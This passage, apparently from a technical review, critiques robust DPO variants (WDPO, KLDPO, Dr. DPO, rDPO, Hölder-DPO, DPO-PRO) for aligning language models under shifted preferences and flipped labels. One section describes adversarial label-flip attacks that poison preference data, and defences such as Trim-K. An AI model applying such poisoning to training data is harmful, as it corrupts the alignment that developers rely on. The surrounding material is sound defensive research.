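- 32.92% at 3,416 characters

Much of the 9-point rise in raw win rate between ε = 0 and ε = 0.01 could therefore also come from longer answers.

The length-controlled win rate is more sensitive to the number of tangents, K, than it should be. It is 22.89%, 23.20% and 19.05% with 5, 6 and 7 tangents. The last figure is below the control without an adversary, so adding one line to the six erased the entire gain. Chu and colleagues suggest that more lines may complicate the optimisation or amplify small errors. Another possible explanation is that the extra tangent to −log p lies closer to p = 0, which would give the follower a steeper loss to exploit and make the worst case more pessimistic. K would then control pessimism as the radius does, and tuning one without the other would tell a developer little.

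The group-size results are inconsistent with the paper's other results. Groups of 100, 200 and 300 pairs give length-controlled win rates of 13.70%, 14.81% and 16.95%, all below the control, yet other runs in the paper reach 23% or 24% with the default group size of 100. The raw win rate is lower than the length-controlled one in these runs, as it is for DPO on the seed, but higher in all other SSAPO runs. The answers were therefore probably much shorter than in the other SSAPO runs, perhaps because Chu and colleagues trained for fewer rounds. The win rate does rise with group size, as expected if larger groups approximate the game better, but a 3-point difference across three single runs is weak support for this.

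The February version also plots progress over the three rounds and reports a steady rise in the first two. The third round is the largest, with 30,000 of the 58,000 self-labelled samples, so self-annotation seems to stop helping before the prompts are used up.

The most direct test of robustness flips 25% of the labels. Chu and colleagues report that Mistral's performance falls and Llama's rises. Random flips at this rate halve the average signal in the labels, so they should hurt any method. Chance is a more likely explanation for Llama's improvement than robustness, as is the possibility that Llama hardly depends on these labels, which is plausible because Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already learned from Meta's preference data. Showing that the adversary protects a model requires comparing that model with one trained at ε = 0 on the same flipped labels, because a comparison between clean and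 flipped data measures how much the labels matter.

### Later results with few labels

Later work also shows how much the setup matters. *S-SPPO* (2026) includes three rounds of plain iterative DPO on Mistral-7B as a baseline. Without an adversary, the rounds reach length-controlled win rates of 23.81%, 24.23% and 22.30%, about the same as SSAPO's best figure. But these runs follow the pipeline of SPPO, an earlier self-play method, which starts from Mistral's own instruction-tuned model and takes its labels from PairRM, an external reward model. SSAPO does not use an external reward model.

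But the SSAPO paper reports 11.87% for a baseline with nearly the same description, iterative DPO on Mistral-7B with PairRM labels. These two versions of the method differ by about 12 points, more than twice the adversary's largest effect. The starting model probably explains much of this gap.

*S-SPPO* also lists a model from Snorkel that went through three rounds of DPO with PairRM labels and reached 26.39%. The method in this comparison most similar to SSAPO is Self-Rewarding, in which a language model judges its own answers. The raw win rate of its 70-billion-parameter model rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44% over three rounds, while its answers grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. SSAPO reached a much higher raw win rate, 35.82%, with a model a tenth of the size, but raw win rate is the measure that answer length distorts most.

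*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) reduces the need for labels further. Its method, SSPO, trains on 611 labelled pairs (1% of UltraFeedback) and 20,786 unpaired responses from UltraChat. SSPO pseudo-labels these existing responses, whereas in SSAPO the policy generates new responses and ranks them. With 1% of the labels, SSPO often scores higher than baselines with 10%, including DPO, ORPO, SimPO and KTO, which train directly on preference labels, and SPA and SSRM, which are designed for scarce labels. SSAPO is not among the baselines, so the results do not show whether its adversary over margins uses a small set of labels better than pseudo-labelling does.

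## Robust DPO over shifted preference data

In SGPO the follower can change only the margins. Xu and colleagues instead let the adversary change the data that produce the margins, which are the prompt, both responses and the label. They developed two such versions of DPO, Wasserstein DPO (WDPO), which limits the adversary with a Wasserstein ball, and Kullback-Leibler DPO (KLDPO), which limits it with a KL ball.

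### One ball around everything

A data point z consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. Xu and colleagues assume that, for the training data, someone draws a prompt, the fine-tuned model writes two independent responses to it, and an annotator picks one according to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability of z is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, and the ambiguity set is a ball around this joint distribution. The objective is the min-max problem from the beginning, with the DPO loss of z as ℓ(z).

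A single radius therefore covers every kind of change. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) class both methods as robust to overall uncertainty, with no separate component for annotator groups, prompts or labels. The developer needs no information about who labelled what, but a developer who trusts the labels and expects new prompts cannot build this into the ball. Kim and colleagues expect the opposite. Developers control how they collect prompts and responses, so more data reduces uncertainty about those, but uncertainty about human preferences remains.

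### WDPO and the gradient of a text

WDPO uses a ball of order 2. Xu and colleagues replace the inner maximisation by the gradient-norm penalty described earlier and minimise

average DPO loss + ε · √(average of ‖∇_z ℓ(z_i)‖²).

The theorem behind this step gives an error of order 1/n for n pairs, provided that the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Sampling error also shrinks at that rate, but the difference between annotators and later users does not, so the theorem does not cover the case WDPO was designed for.

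The gradient ∇_z ℓ measures how fast the loss changes as the data point changes, but text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so it cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. The first layer of a language model replaces each token with a vector of numbers, its embedding, and Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to these vectors.

This makes the actual adversary much weaker than the one in the objective. It can slightly shift the embeddings of the prompt and the responses, usually to points that match no token. It cannot swap a word, introduce a new prompt or reverse a label, which is discrete like the text and has no embedding here. But the paper's motivating example, a later population that prefers the other completion, amounts to a reversal of labels.

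The log-linear penalty derived earlier pulls θ towards θ_ref only if the gradient also passes through the reference policy. DPO code commonly treats the reference log-probabilities as constants. The gradient then involves the length of θ itself, and the penalty instead pulls the policy towards ignoring its input.

Training on several GPUs forced a further change. Each GPU holds only a few pairs at a time, so the average under the square root is very noisy. Xu and colleagues therefore dropped the root and gave each pair its own loss,

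ℓ(z_i) + ε‖∇_z ℓ(z_i)‖².

They justify this by noting that √x < x for x > 1, so the new penalty is an upper bound on the old one. But when the average squared gradient is below 1, the inequality reverses and the new penalty is weaker.

The dual problem gives a better justification for the formula. If the adversary incurs a fixed penalty λ per unit of squared distance, its best small move along a gradient g gains ‖g‖²/(4λ). The coefficient 0.005, used in several runs, thus corresponds to λ = 50. With this penalty, the adversary moves each point by 0.01 times its gradient, so the coefficient does not set a fixed radius, and the implied radius shrinks as the policy fits the data and the gradients become smaller.

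WDPO also takes more compute than DPO. DPO computes one gradient per step, with respect to the parameters. WDPO first computes the gradient with respect to the embeddings and then differentiates the penalty, which contains that gradient, with respect to the parameters.

### KLDPO and its weights

Since a KL adversary can only reweight existing pairs, its best choice has an exact formula. Let ℓ_i be the loss of pair i under the current policy. The adversary picks weights p_i that add up to 1 and maximise Σ p_i ℓ_i, subject to

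Σ p_i log(p_i / (1/n)) ≤ ρ.

Attach a multiplier τ to this limit and a multiplier μ to the requirement that the weights add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p_i to zero gives

ℓ_i − τ(log(n p_i) + 1) − μ = 0,

so p_i = (1/n) · e^((ℓ_i − μ − τ)/τ). The multiplier μ is the same for every pair and only scales the weights to the right total, which leaves

p_i = e^(ℓ_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j/τ).

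Xu and colleagues subtract the average loss from ℓ_i in the exponent, but this has no effect once the weights are normalised. For each batch, KLDPO collects the losses from all GPUs, computes the weights, and takes a gradient step on the weighted DPO loss. It therefore needs little more computation than DPO.

Suppose again that half the pairs have margin 2 and half have margin 0.5, with losses of 0.127 and 0.474. The lower-margin pairs get 59% of the weight at a temperature of τ = 1 and 97% at τ = 0.1. The corresponding KL radii are 0.015 and 0.56, out of a possible maximum of log 2 ≈ 0.69.

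In a true KL ball the radius is fixed, and τ follows from the losses. KLDPO fixes τ, so the radius changes during training. It is large when the losses differ a lot and close to zero when they are nearly equal.

The effect of the temperature τ also depends on β, the constant that converts log-probabilities into margins. In the experiments with Llama models, β was 0.01. Near a margin of zero, if one pair's log-probability difference is 10 units lower than another's, its loss is about 0.05 higher. Its weight is then 1.6 times the other pair's at τ = 0.1, and about 22,000 times (e^10) at τ = 0.005, the value in some of the runs with larger models. Long responses can easily differ by 10 units, so a single pair could dominate a batch of 128.

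KLDPO gives more weight to high-loss pairs, including the many that have wrong labels. This matters when *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses it as a baseline on reversed labels. If later users prefer the other completion in a pair, KLDPO can prepare for them only if some annotators preferred it too.

### What the estimation theorems prove

Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters WDPO and KLDPO learn from n preference pairs differ from those they would learn from unlimited data by an error of order n^(−1/4). For DPO, the error is of order n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data for DPO and 16 times as much for WDPO and KLDPO.

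These theorems bound the distance to the robust optimum, not the regret when preferences shift. In the single-feature example, the robust optimum's largest regret was about three times DPO's, and more data only brings a policy closer to that optimum. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because DPO converges to a different policy.

The theorems assume that the policies are log-linear, as before, with parameter vectors of length at most B. They also assume coverage, meaning that there is a constant c > 0 such that the average of (φ·u)² is at least c for every vector u of length 1 and every distribution in the ball, where φ is again the feature difference. The adversary therefore cannot remove all information about any direction.

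The coverage assumption is very restrictive in high dimensions, though Xu and colleagues call it moderately restrictive. Since φ has length at most 2, its mean squared components along d perpendicular directions add up to at most 4, so the smallest is at most 4/d. With 1,000 features, the root mean square of φ in the weakest direction is at most about 0.063. An adversary with an order-2 ball of that radius around the feature differences can set φ to zero in that direction for every pair, which violates the assumption. Nietert and Kuhn's least-squares result, described earlier, also depended on the size of the radius relative to the weakest feature.

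With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound for WDPO is

‖θ_n − θ_robust‖² ≤ (K / (γc)) · √(8 log(2/δ) / n),

where K = log(1 + e^(4βB)) is the largest possible loss and γ = β² σ(4βB) σ(−4βB) is the least curvature of the loss. The proof first shows that the robust loss on the sample is within order n^(−1/2) of the robust loss on the whole population. Because the robust loss curves upwards, a policy with nearly the lowest loss must also have nearly the right parameters, but the curvature controls the square of the distance. This is where the fourth root comes from. The proof for DPO works with the gradient at the optimum and avoids this loss.

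The constants make these bounds uninformative at realistic sample sizes, so only their rates in n can be of interest. With β = 0.1, B = 2.5, 1,000 features and 95% confidence, the WDPO bound improves on the trivial bound of 5, the largest possible distance between two parameter vectors of length at most 2.5, only with more than 1.3 billion pairs. DPO's own bound requires over 400 million. The KLDPO bound has an additional factor of e^(L/(2τ)), where L is the largest loss and τ the smallest multiplier allowed. With L at least log 2 and τ = 0.005, this factor alone is at least 10^30.

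Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, found a gap in the proofs. The proofs first show that the sample loss is close to the population loss for one fixed policy, then apply this result to the trained policy, which depends on the sample. A policy chosen for doing well on the sample may have done well partly by luck, so the result has to hold for all policies at once. Their repair makes the squared error grow with √d but leaves the rate in n unchanged.

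Sahu and Wells also prove the faster n^(−1/2) rate for their own Wasserstein and KL methods, which fit differences in reward by least squares. It is less clear whether this rate holds for WDPO and KLDPO. Sahu and Wells claim in their introduction that the same technique gives the faster rate for both, but in their conclusion they only conjecture it for DPO-based objectives under certain conditions. In October 2026, Jian and Yang still proved only n^(−1/4) for their robust DPO method, where n is the size of the smallest annotator group.

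The slow rate is probably a weakness of the proofs. In the single-feature example, the robust margin w satisfies σ(w) = share − ε, where the share is the fraction of pairs with φ = +1. With 1,000 pairs, the share has a standard error of 0.014. The robust margin then has a standard error of 0.060, which is smaller than the 0.072 for DPO's margin, and both shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

### Tests with shifted rewards

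The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a dataset of short texts that express emotions. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to score texts for anger, fear and three other emotions, and used its scores as rewards. The policy completed the first four tokens of each text, twice per prompt. The labels followed a mixed reward,

α · anger + (1 − α) · fear,

with α = 0.1, so fear dominated. They then evaluated the policies at values of α from 0 to 1. A second version multiplied powers of the two scores instead of adding them.

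DPO did best near the training mixture and much worse as the reward moved towards anger. WDPO and KLDPO kept a stable reward over the whole range and beat DPO under shift. Sahu and Wells repeated the experiment and found the same ordering, but called the gains over DPO modest.

A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks. For the additive mixture, a policy's average reward at α is α times its average anger score plus (1 − α) times its average fear score, so the curve is a straight line that is flat whenever the two averages are equal. A policy that learned less about fear would also have a flatter line, so a fair control would be DPO with fewer epochs or a larger β. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the better completion wins at most 73% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. The labels are therefore very noisy, and any method that restrains the policy may benefit from this.

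In the second experiment the rewards came from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on responses to prompts from HelpSteer2, with labels based on two equally weighted objectives, and evaluated it on five. They did this for three pairs of training objectives:

- truthfulness and complexity
- helpfulness and coherence
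- correctness and helpfulness

Both robust methods beat DPO on all five evaluation objectives in all three cases. The third case is the most revealing because its training reward was the average of correctness and helpfulness, two of the five objectives. The robust methods scored higher on both, and therefore on their average, so they beat DPO even without a shift. Training against an adversary normally lowers performance somewhat on the original distribution, as with policies A and B at the beginning, so robustness probably doesn't explain the gain. DPO may have overfitted in four epochs, or the extra terms may act as ordinary regularisation.

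Sahu and Wells added a test on human preferences. They trained two Llama models on HelpSteer2 prompts with ArmoRM's labels, then measured how often the trained policy had a positive margin on HH-RLHF pairs that human annotators had labelled.

| Method | Positive margins, 1B model (%) | Positive margins, 8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| WDPO | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
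| REBEL, no adversary | 73.8 | 75.0 |

The gains over DPO are 1.3 to 2.5 points, and each figure has a stated uncertainty of about 1.5. REBEL, the reward-regression method that Sahu and Wells build on, has no adversary and still beats WDPO on both models, so replacing DPO's loss helped about as much as making it robust. HH-RLHF also has many doubtful labels, as shown earlier, which limits what we can conclude from differences this small.

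### The leaderboard results

In the third experiment, Xu and colleagues generated ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and trained on the best and worst of each ten. They tested the models on OpenLLM Leaderboard v2, which has six public benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, MATH consists of competition problems, and MUSR tests multi-step reasoning about a story. BBH, GPQA and MMLU cover difficult reasoning, science questions and general knowledge. The table gives the share of correct answers.

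| Model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B, KLDPO (τ = 0.05) | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1B, WDPO (coefficient 0.01) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
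| 3B, WDPO (coefficient 0.005) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

KLDPO's gains are mostly on IFEval and MATH. The other benchmarks barely change, except for MUSR, where the 8B model's score falls from 0.44 to 0.34. Most of that drop comes from two of the three MUSR tasks, placing objects (0.40 to 0.26) and allocating people to teams (0.35 to 0.24). WDPO's scores are much closer to DPO's. On the 3B model, it gains 7 points on IFEval and loses 2 on MATH.

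These benchmarks test the policy under a shift in task, not a shift in preferences. Each question has a correct answer or a rule that a program can check, so the scores don't depend on annotators' tastes. A better score shows that the policy kept or gained general ability while learning to score well under ArmoRM, which is useful but doesn't require a robust treatment of preferences.

The figures for DPO suggest that preference training damaged some of the models. After DPO, the 8B model solves 3% of the MATH problems and the 1B model solves 8%. The 8B model's IFEval score also fell from 0.62 after two epochs to 0.53 after four. KLDPO may therefore have mainly prevented damage. The table doesn't show whether this is so, because it has no row for the models before preference training. Xu and colleagues also report no error bars, and they trained the two larger models at much lower temperatures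 (τ) than the 1B model, so the table does not separate the effect of size from that of temperature.

Xu and colleagues report no WDPO result for the 8B model, citing limited computing resources. They trained their Llama models on eight H100 GPUs and say WDPO scales less well because of its double gradient. Sahu and Wells did train an 8B model with WDPO for their HH-RLHF test, so the obstacle is the amount of compute available. But at that size, WDPO's only result here is a gain of 1.3 points over DPO, about as large as the uncertainty in that gain.

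## Wrong labels and the direction of reweighting

KLDPO's adversary puts the most weight on the pairs that the policy fits worst. The weights start out equal, but once the policy has learned the general pattern of the preferences, the pairs that contradict this pattern have the highest losses. Many of these pairs are mislabelled.

Suppose four pairs have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and the last pair is mislabeled. At temperature τ = 1, KLDPO gives that pair 67% of the total weight. With the opposite sign in the exponent, it would get 5%.

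A pair's influence on the policy update is its weight times the slope of its logistic loss, which is 1 − e^(−ℓ) at loss ℓ and so increases with the loss. Under plain DPO, the mislabelled fourth pair already has 62% of the total influence. Worst-case weighting raises this to 90%, and weighting with the opposite sign lowers it to 22%. If the fourth pair came instead from a group of users that the data underrepresents, 90% would be the better figure.

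### Dr. DPO and its sign

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, set out to protect DPO from reversed labels with the tool that KLDPO later used, a KL ball around the training data. Their method, Dr. DPO, solves

max over Q with KL(Q ‖ P̂) ≤ ρ of E_Q[log σ(ξ)],

where P̂ is the training distribution. Since log σ(ξ) is the negative of the loss, this maximum finds the distribution on which the policy does best, whereas a worst-case adversary would look for the minimum. The calculation that gave KLDPO's weights now gives pair i a weight proportional to e^(−ℓ_i/τ). Putting these weights back into the objective gives the Dr. DPO loss,

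−τ log((1/n) Σ_i e^(−ℓ_i/τ)).

Wu and colleagues write β′ for τ and call the resulting distribution the worst case, but their weight formula, code and small example all favour low-loss pairs. In the example, a correct pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a reversed one −1.0. At τ = 0.1 the weights are 2.0 and 0.0, which raises the weighted sum of the log-likelihoods from −1.1 to −0.2, whereas an adversary would lower it.

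The same sign affects their generalisation bound. They present it as an upper bound on the loss over an ideal, correctly labelled distribution, but the proof gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood, which is a lower bound on the loss. For the four pairs above, the Dr. DPO loss at τ = 1 is 0.43, while the average loss is 0.65. The Dr. DPO loss therefore can't be an upper bound on the loss for every distribution in the ball, because the ball contains the training data.

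There is a better argument for the method. At τ = 1, the default, e^(−ℓ) equals σ(ξ), so training maximises the average probability that the policy assigns to the labels. If annotators reverse a share η of the labels at random, a pair contributes on average

(1 − η) σ(ξ) + η σ(−ξ) = (1 − 2η) σ(ξ) + η.

The reversals only rescale the objective and add a constant, so with enough data the best policy is the same for every η below one half. The developer doesn't need to know η.

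Dr. DPO's reweighting can make the model overconfident. In the single-feature example, DPO learns a margin of 1.05 from the noisy labels instead of the correct 2.20. Dr. DPO at τ = 1 maximises 0.74 σ(w) + 0.26 σ(−w), which keeps growing with w, so the best margin is infinite. The method treats every minority label as an error, including those from the 10% of annotators who preferred the other response. For τ above 1, its best margin is 1.05 / (1 − 1/τ), while KLDPO's is 1.05 / (1 + 1/τ). At τ = 2 these are 2.09 and 0.70, above and below DPO's margin. The 2.09 is close to the correct margin only by coincidence, because τ does not depend on the flip rate.

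### rDPO and a known flip rate

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, took a different route in the same year. They assume that annotators reverse each label independently with a known probability η below one half, and they correct the loss for it. Writing ℓ(ξ) for the logistic loss, the rDPO loss is

ℓ_η(ξ) = [(1 − η) ℓ(ξ) − η ℓ(−ξ)] / (1 − 2η).

The loss ℓ_η is unbiased because its expected value on noisy labels equals the DPO loss on clean ones. For a pair whose true margin is ξ, the label is correct with probability 1 − η, which gives the loss ℓ_η(ξ), and flipped with probability η, which gives ℓ_η(−ξ). In the expected value, the two ℓ(−ξ) terms cancel and ℓ(ξ) has the coefficient [(1 − η)² − η²] / (1 − 2η) = 1.

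The formula becomes more transparent with the identity ℓ(−ξ) = ℓ(ξ) + ξ, which turns it into

ℓ_η(ξ) = ℓ(ξ) − ξ · η / (1 − 2η).

rDPO is DPO plus a constant extra pull on every pair in the direction of its label, whether the label is right or wrong. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a reversed pair therefore pulls harder in the wrong direction than it does under DPO. The method works because most pairs are labeled correctly. With η = 0.25, the extra pull is 0.5 per pair. If the four pairs above all act on the same feature, the three correct ones pull with a combined 2.04 against 1.36 for the wrong one. Under DPO, the wrong pair's pull was stronger than the other three combined, at 0.86 against 0.54.

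For log-linear policies, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the parameters is of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2η), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. The result bounds the distance to the policy that clean labels would give, which is more useful here than KLDPO's bound on the distance to its own robust optimum. Matching DPO on clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data, or 2.8 times at η = 0.2 and 25 times at η = 0.4.

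In practice nobody knows η, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune it. The two possible mistakes do unequal damage. In the single-feature example, where the true rate is 0.2, rDPO behaves as if the share of clean labels in favour of the majority response were (0.74 − η) / (1 − 2η):

- With η set to 0.1, the margin is 1.39, too small but better than DPO's 1.05.
- With 0.2, it is 2.20, which is correct.
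- With 0.25, it is 3.89.
- From 0.26 upwards, the loss has no minimum and the margin grows without limit.

A developer who is unsure should therefore guess low. Getting the sign wrong is another risk. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), which proposes a separate target margin for every pair, prints the rDPO loss with a plus sign instead of a minus and omits the denominator. The resulting loss is label smoothing, which moves the margin in the opposite direction, to 0.59 in this example.

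### Losses that let go of extreme pairs

The main weakness of rDPO is its assumption that labels are flipped at random, since human errors are partly systematic. Most later work drops this assumption and instead limits how much any one preference pair can influence the policy.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) uses the influence function from robust statistics, which measures how far the trained parameters move when a tiny share of wrong labels enters the data. A loss is redescending if this influence falls to zero as the wrong label contradicts the policy more strongly. DPO's loss is not redescending, because the magnitude of its slope approaches 1 rather than 0 for very negative margins.

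With the default setting γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO training loss amounts to 1 − 3p² + 2p³, where p = σ(ξ) and ξ is the margin. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and the magnitude of its slope in ξ, 6p²(1 − p)², approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The slope is steepest at a margin of zero, so a pair has the most influence when the policy is undecided.

Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier variant of DPO has this property and that Dr. DPO behaves like DPO in the limit. Both claims are inconsistent with Dr. DPO's formula, in which a pair's influence on the policy is proportional to σ(ξ)^(1/τ) · σ(−ξ). This factor goes to zero as ξ goes to minus infinity. Their theorem for Hölder-DPO uses the same factor, with γ in place of 1/τ.

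The two methods also share a defect, an infinite best margin in the single-feature example. Swapping p and 1 − p in the Hölder-DPO loss gives 1 minus the loss, so randomly reversing labels only rescales the loss and adds a constant. The defect in Hölder-DPO comes from Fujisawa and colleagues' approximation of an integral in the divergence, which they call coarse.

| Method | Share of total pull from the mislabelled pair | Best margin, single-feature example (correct: 2.20) |
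|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 90% | 0.52 |
| DPO | 62% | 1.05 |
| rDPO, correct η | 40% | 2.20 |
| Dr. DPO, τ = 1 | 22% | unbounded |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 17% | unbounded |

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits the influence of high-loss pairs in each batch by moving losses above the batch's 70th percentile part of the way down to it. After the first 30% of training, it also mixes in the loss under the opposite label for the few pairs that fit that label much better, up to an average share of 0.3 per batch. In the ablation, limiting high losses helped more than mixing in the opposite label.

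An attacker who chooses which labels to reverse is harder to defend against than random label errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* uses the identity above, which shows that reversing a label adds ξ to the loss. For a log-linear policy, the gradient of ξ is β times the feature difference φ, whatever the parameters are, so a defender can calculate the damage from a reversal before training. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest impact, while Soft-Trim-K only reduces their weight. The paper's bounds hold for every attack of at most K reversals and account separately for the bias from removing good pairs and the effect of the reversals that remain.

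Trimming can also be combined with worst-case training. DORO, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues published in 2021 for classification, drops a set share of the highest-loss points and applies worst-case training to the rest. In the four-pair example, dropping the highest-loss pair leaves the others with weights of 30%, 33% and 37%. This works if wrong labels have higher losses than every neglected group, which the developer has to assume.

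### Experiments with reversed labels

The usual test is to reverse a random share of the training labels and evaluate on untouched data. Two groups ran it on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Wu and colleagues used HH-RLHF and measured how often the policy had a positive margin on test pairs. Liu and colleagues used the safety labels of PKU-SafeRLHF and measured win rates with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

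| Data and method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| HH-RLHF, rDPO | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| HH-RLHF, Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | – |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 | – |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 | – |
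| PKU-SafeRLHF, CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 | – |

Dr. DPO beats DPO at every flip rate, but most of its lead is present before any labels are flipped. On HH-RLHF it leads by 2.6 points at 0% and 3.6 points at 40%. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead at 0% to errors already in the dataset. That is plausible for HH-RLHF but much less so for PKU-SafeRLHF, where Dr. DPO leads by 13 points at 0% and Pan and colleagues' label checker flagged only 1.4% of the labels. The method probably helps there for some other reason, perhaps because its tendency towards large margins moves the policy further from an unsafe starting model.

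Wu and colleagues' win rates are harder to interpret. With GPT-4 as the judge on HH-RLHF, DPO's win rate falls from 54.4% on the original data to 49.0% with 40% of the labels reversed, while Dr. DPO's rises from 56.7% to 61.7%. Random errors should not improve a policy, so these win rates are uncertain by at least several points. At 40% reversals, Dr. DPO's policy was slightly closer to the reference than DPO's, with a KL divergence of 7.96 against 8.32, so the overconfidence had done no visible harm after one epoch.

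Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by having GPT-2-large continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. With 40% of 10,000 labels reversed, rDPO kept a mean reward of 0.99 throughout training, the same as DPO on clean labels, while DPO on the noisy labels ended at 0.88. On HH-RLHF with its original labels, rDPO worked best with η = 0.1 and improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO.

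Fujisawa and colleagues repeated the film-review task with ten random seeds and flip rates up to 40%. Hölder-DPO came first at every rate, with a mean reward of 0.94 at 40%, so their version of rDPO must have scored below the 0.99 reported in the original rDPO paper. They also reversed 40% of the labels in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset. With the 12-billion-parameter NeMo model, the GPT-4 win rates were 64.7% for Hölder-DPO, 62.0% for Dr. DPO, 60.2% for DPO and 59.9% for rDPO. The order was the same with an 8-billion-parameter model.

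The most practical result in the Hölder-DPO paper is that cleaning the data beat changing the loss. After training, the method ranks the pairs by the probability that the policy assigns to the label and removes the lowest, as many as the estimated error rate implies. The estimate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% but too low beyond that, reaching only 24% at a true rate of 40%. On HH-RLHF, the estimate was about 25%. DPO trained on the remaining pairs beat Hölder-DPO trained on all of them.

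Many of the removed pairs were not reversed, however. Often both responses gave the information sought in a harmful request, so neither was clearly better. Cho and colleagues object to most robust losses for this reason. Their method, PLC-DPO, estimates whether a label is clean, reversed or uninformative.

### Against a worst-case method

Kim and colleagues compared both directions of reweighting on the same data. Their method, DPO-PRO, lets its worst-case adversary change only the labels, so unlike KLDPO it doesn't give whole pairs more weight. They trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback and used a reward model to compare the policy's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset.

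| Method | Win rate, no reversals (%) | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

In Kim and colleagues' reward-model results at 30% noise, Dr. DPO is best and all three versions of DPO-PRO are below plain DPO. This contradicts their claim that DPO-PRO wins at every noise level by these measures. A GPT-4o-mini judge gave the same order, with 38.8% for Dr. DPO, 36.2% for DPO and at most 35.2% for DPO-PRO.

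At 60% the order reverses, as it should, because a 90% preference becomes 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42%, and the labels now favour the worse response. Dr. DPO relies on the majority, which is wrong, while DPO-PRO learns less from all labels. The largest radius performs best in this column because it is best to ignore such data. A 60% error rate is far above any measured in real datasets.

In the second experiment, a model writes reward functions for a public health programme. With 30% of the labels reversed, DPO-PRO scored 63.9%, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO 45.0%. With no labels reversed, they scored 35.3%, 40.0% and 55.0% respectively. Both robust methods improved greatly when the labels got worse, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of noise.

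*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain for a worst-case method on corrupted labels. Its adversary changes the ranking of several responses to one prompt, which helps most when the errors affect the top of the ranking. Like DPO-PRO, the method cannot shift weight from one prompt to another, so it avoids the 67% problem.

### A small radius or an early stop

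A weaker adversary than the one in the four-pair example puts less weight on wrong labels, but it also does little for neglected groups. At τ = 10, the mislabelled pair gets 28.5% of the weight, barely more than its equal share of 25%. A developer who wants protection in case a group that supplies 10% of the pairs turns out to be 20% of the users needs a KL radius of 0.044. If 5% of the pairs are mislabelled and have the highest losses, an adversary with that radius raises their share of the weight to almost 13%.

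A small radius also cannot do better than DPO against wrong labels, because the method approaches DPO as the radius shrinks. This fits the DPO-PRO results, where the smallest radius came closest to plain DPO at 30% reversals but stayed slightly below it.

The GPT-2 experiment by Xu and colleagues is some evidence on the other side, since KLDPO held up better than DPO there despite very noisy labels. But that noise came from close calls, not wrong labels.

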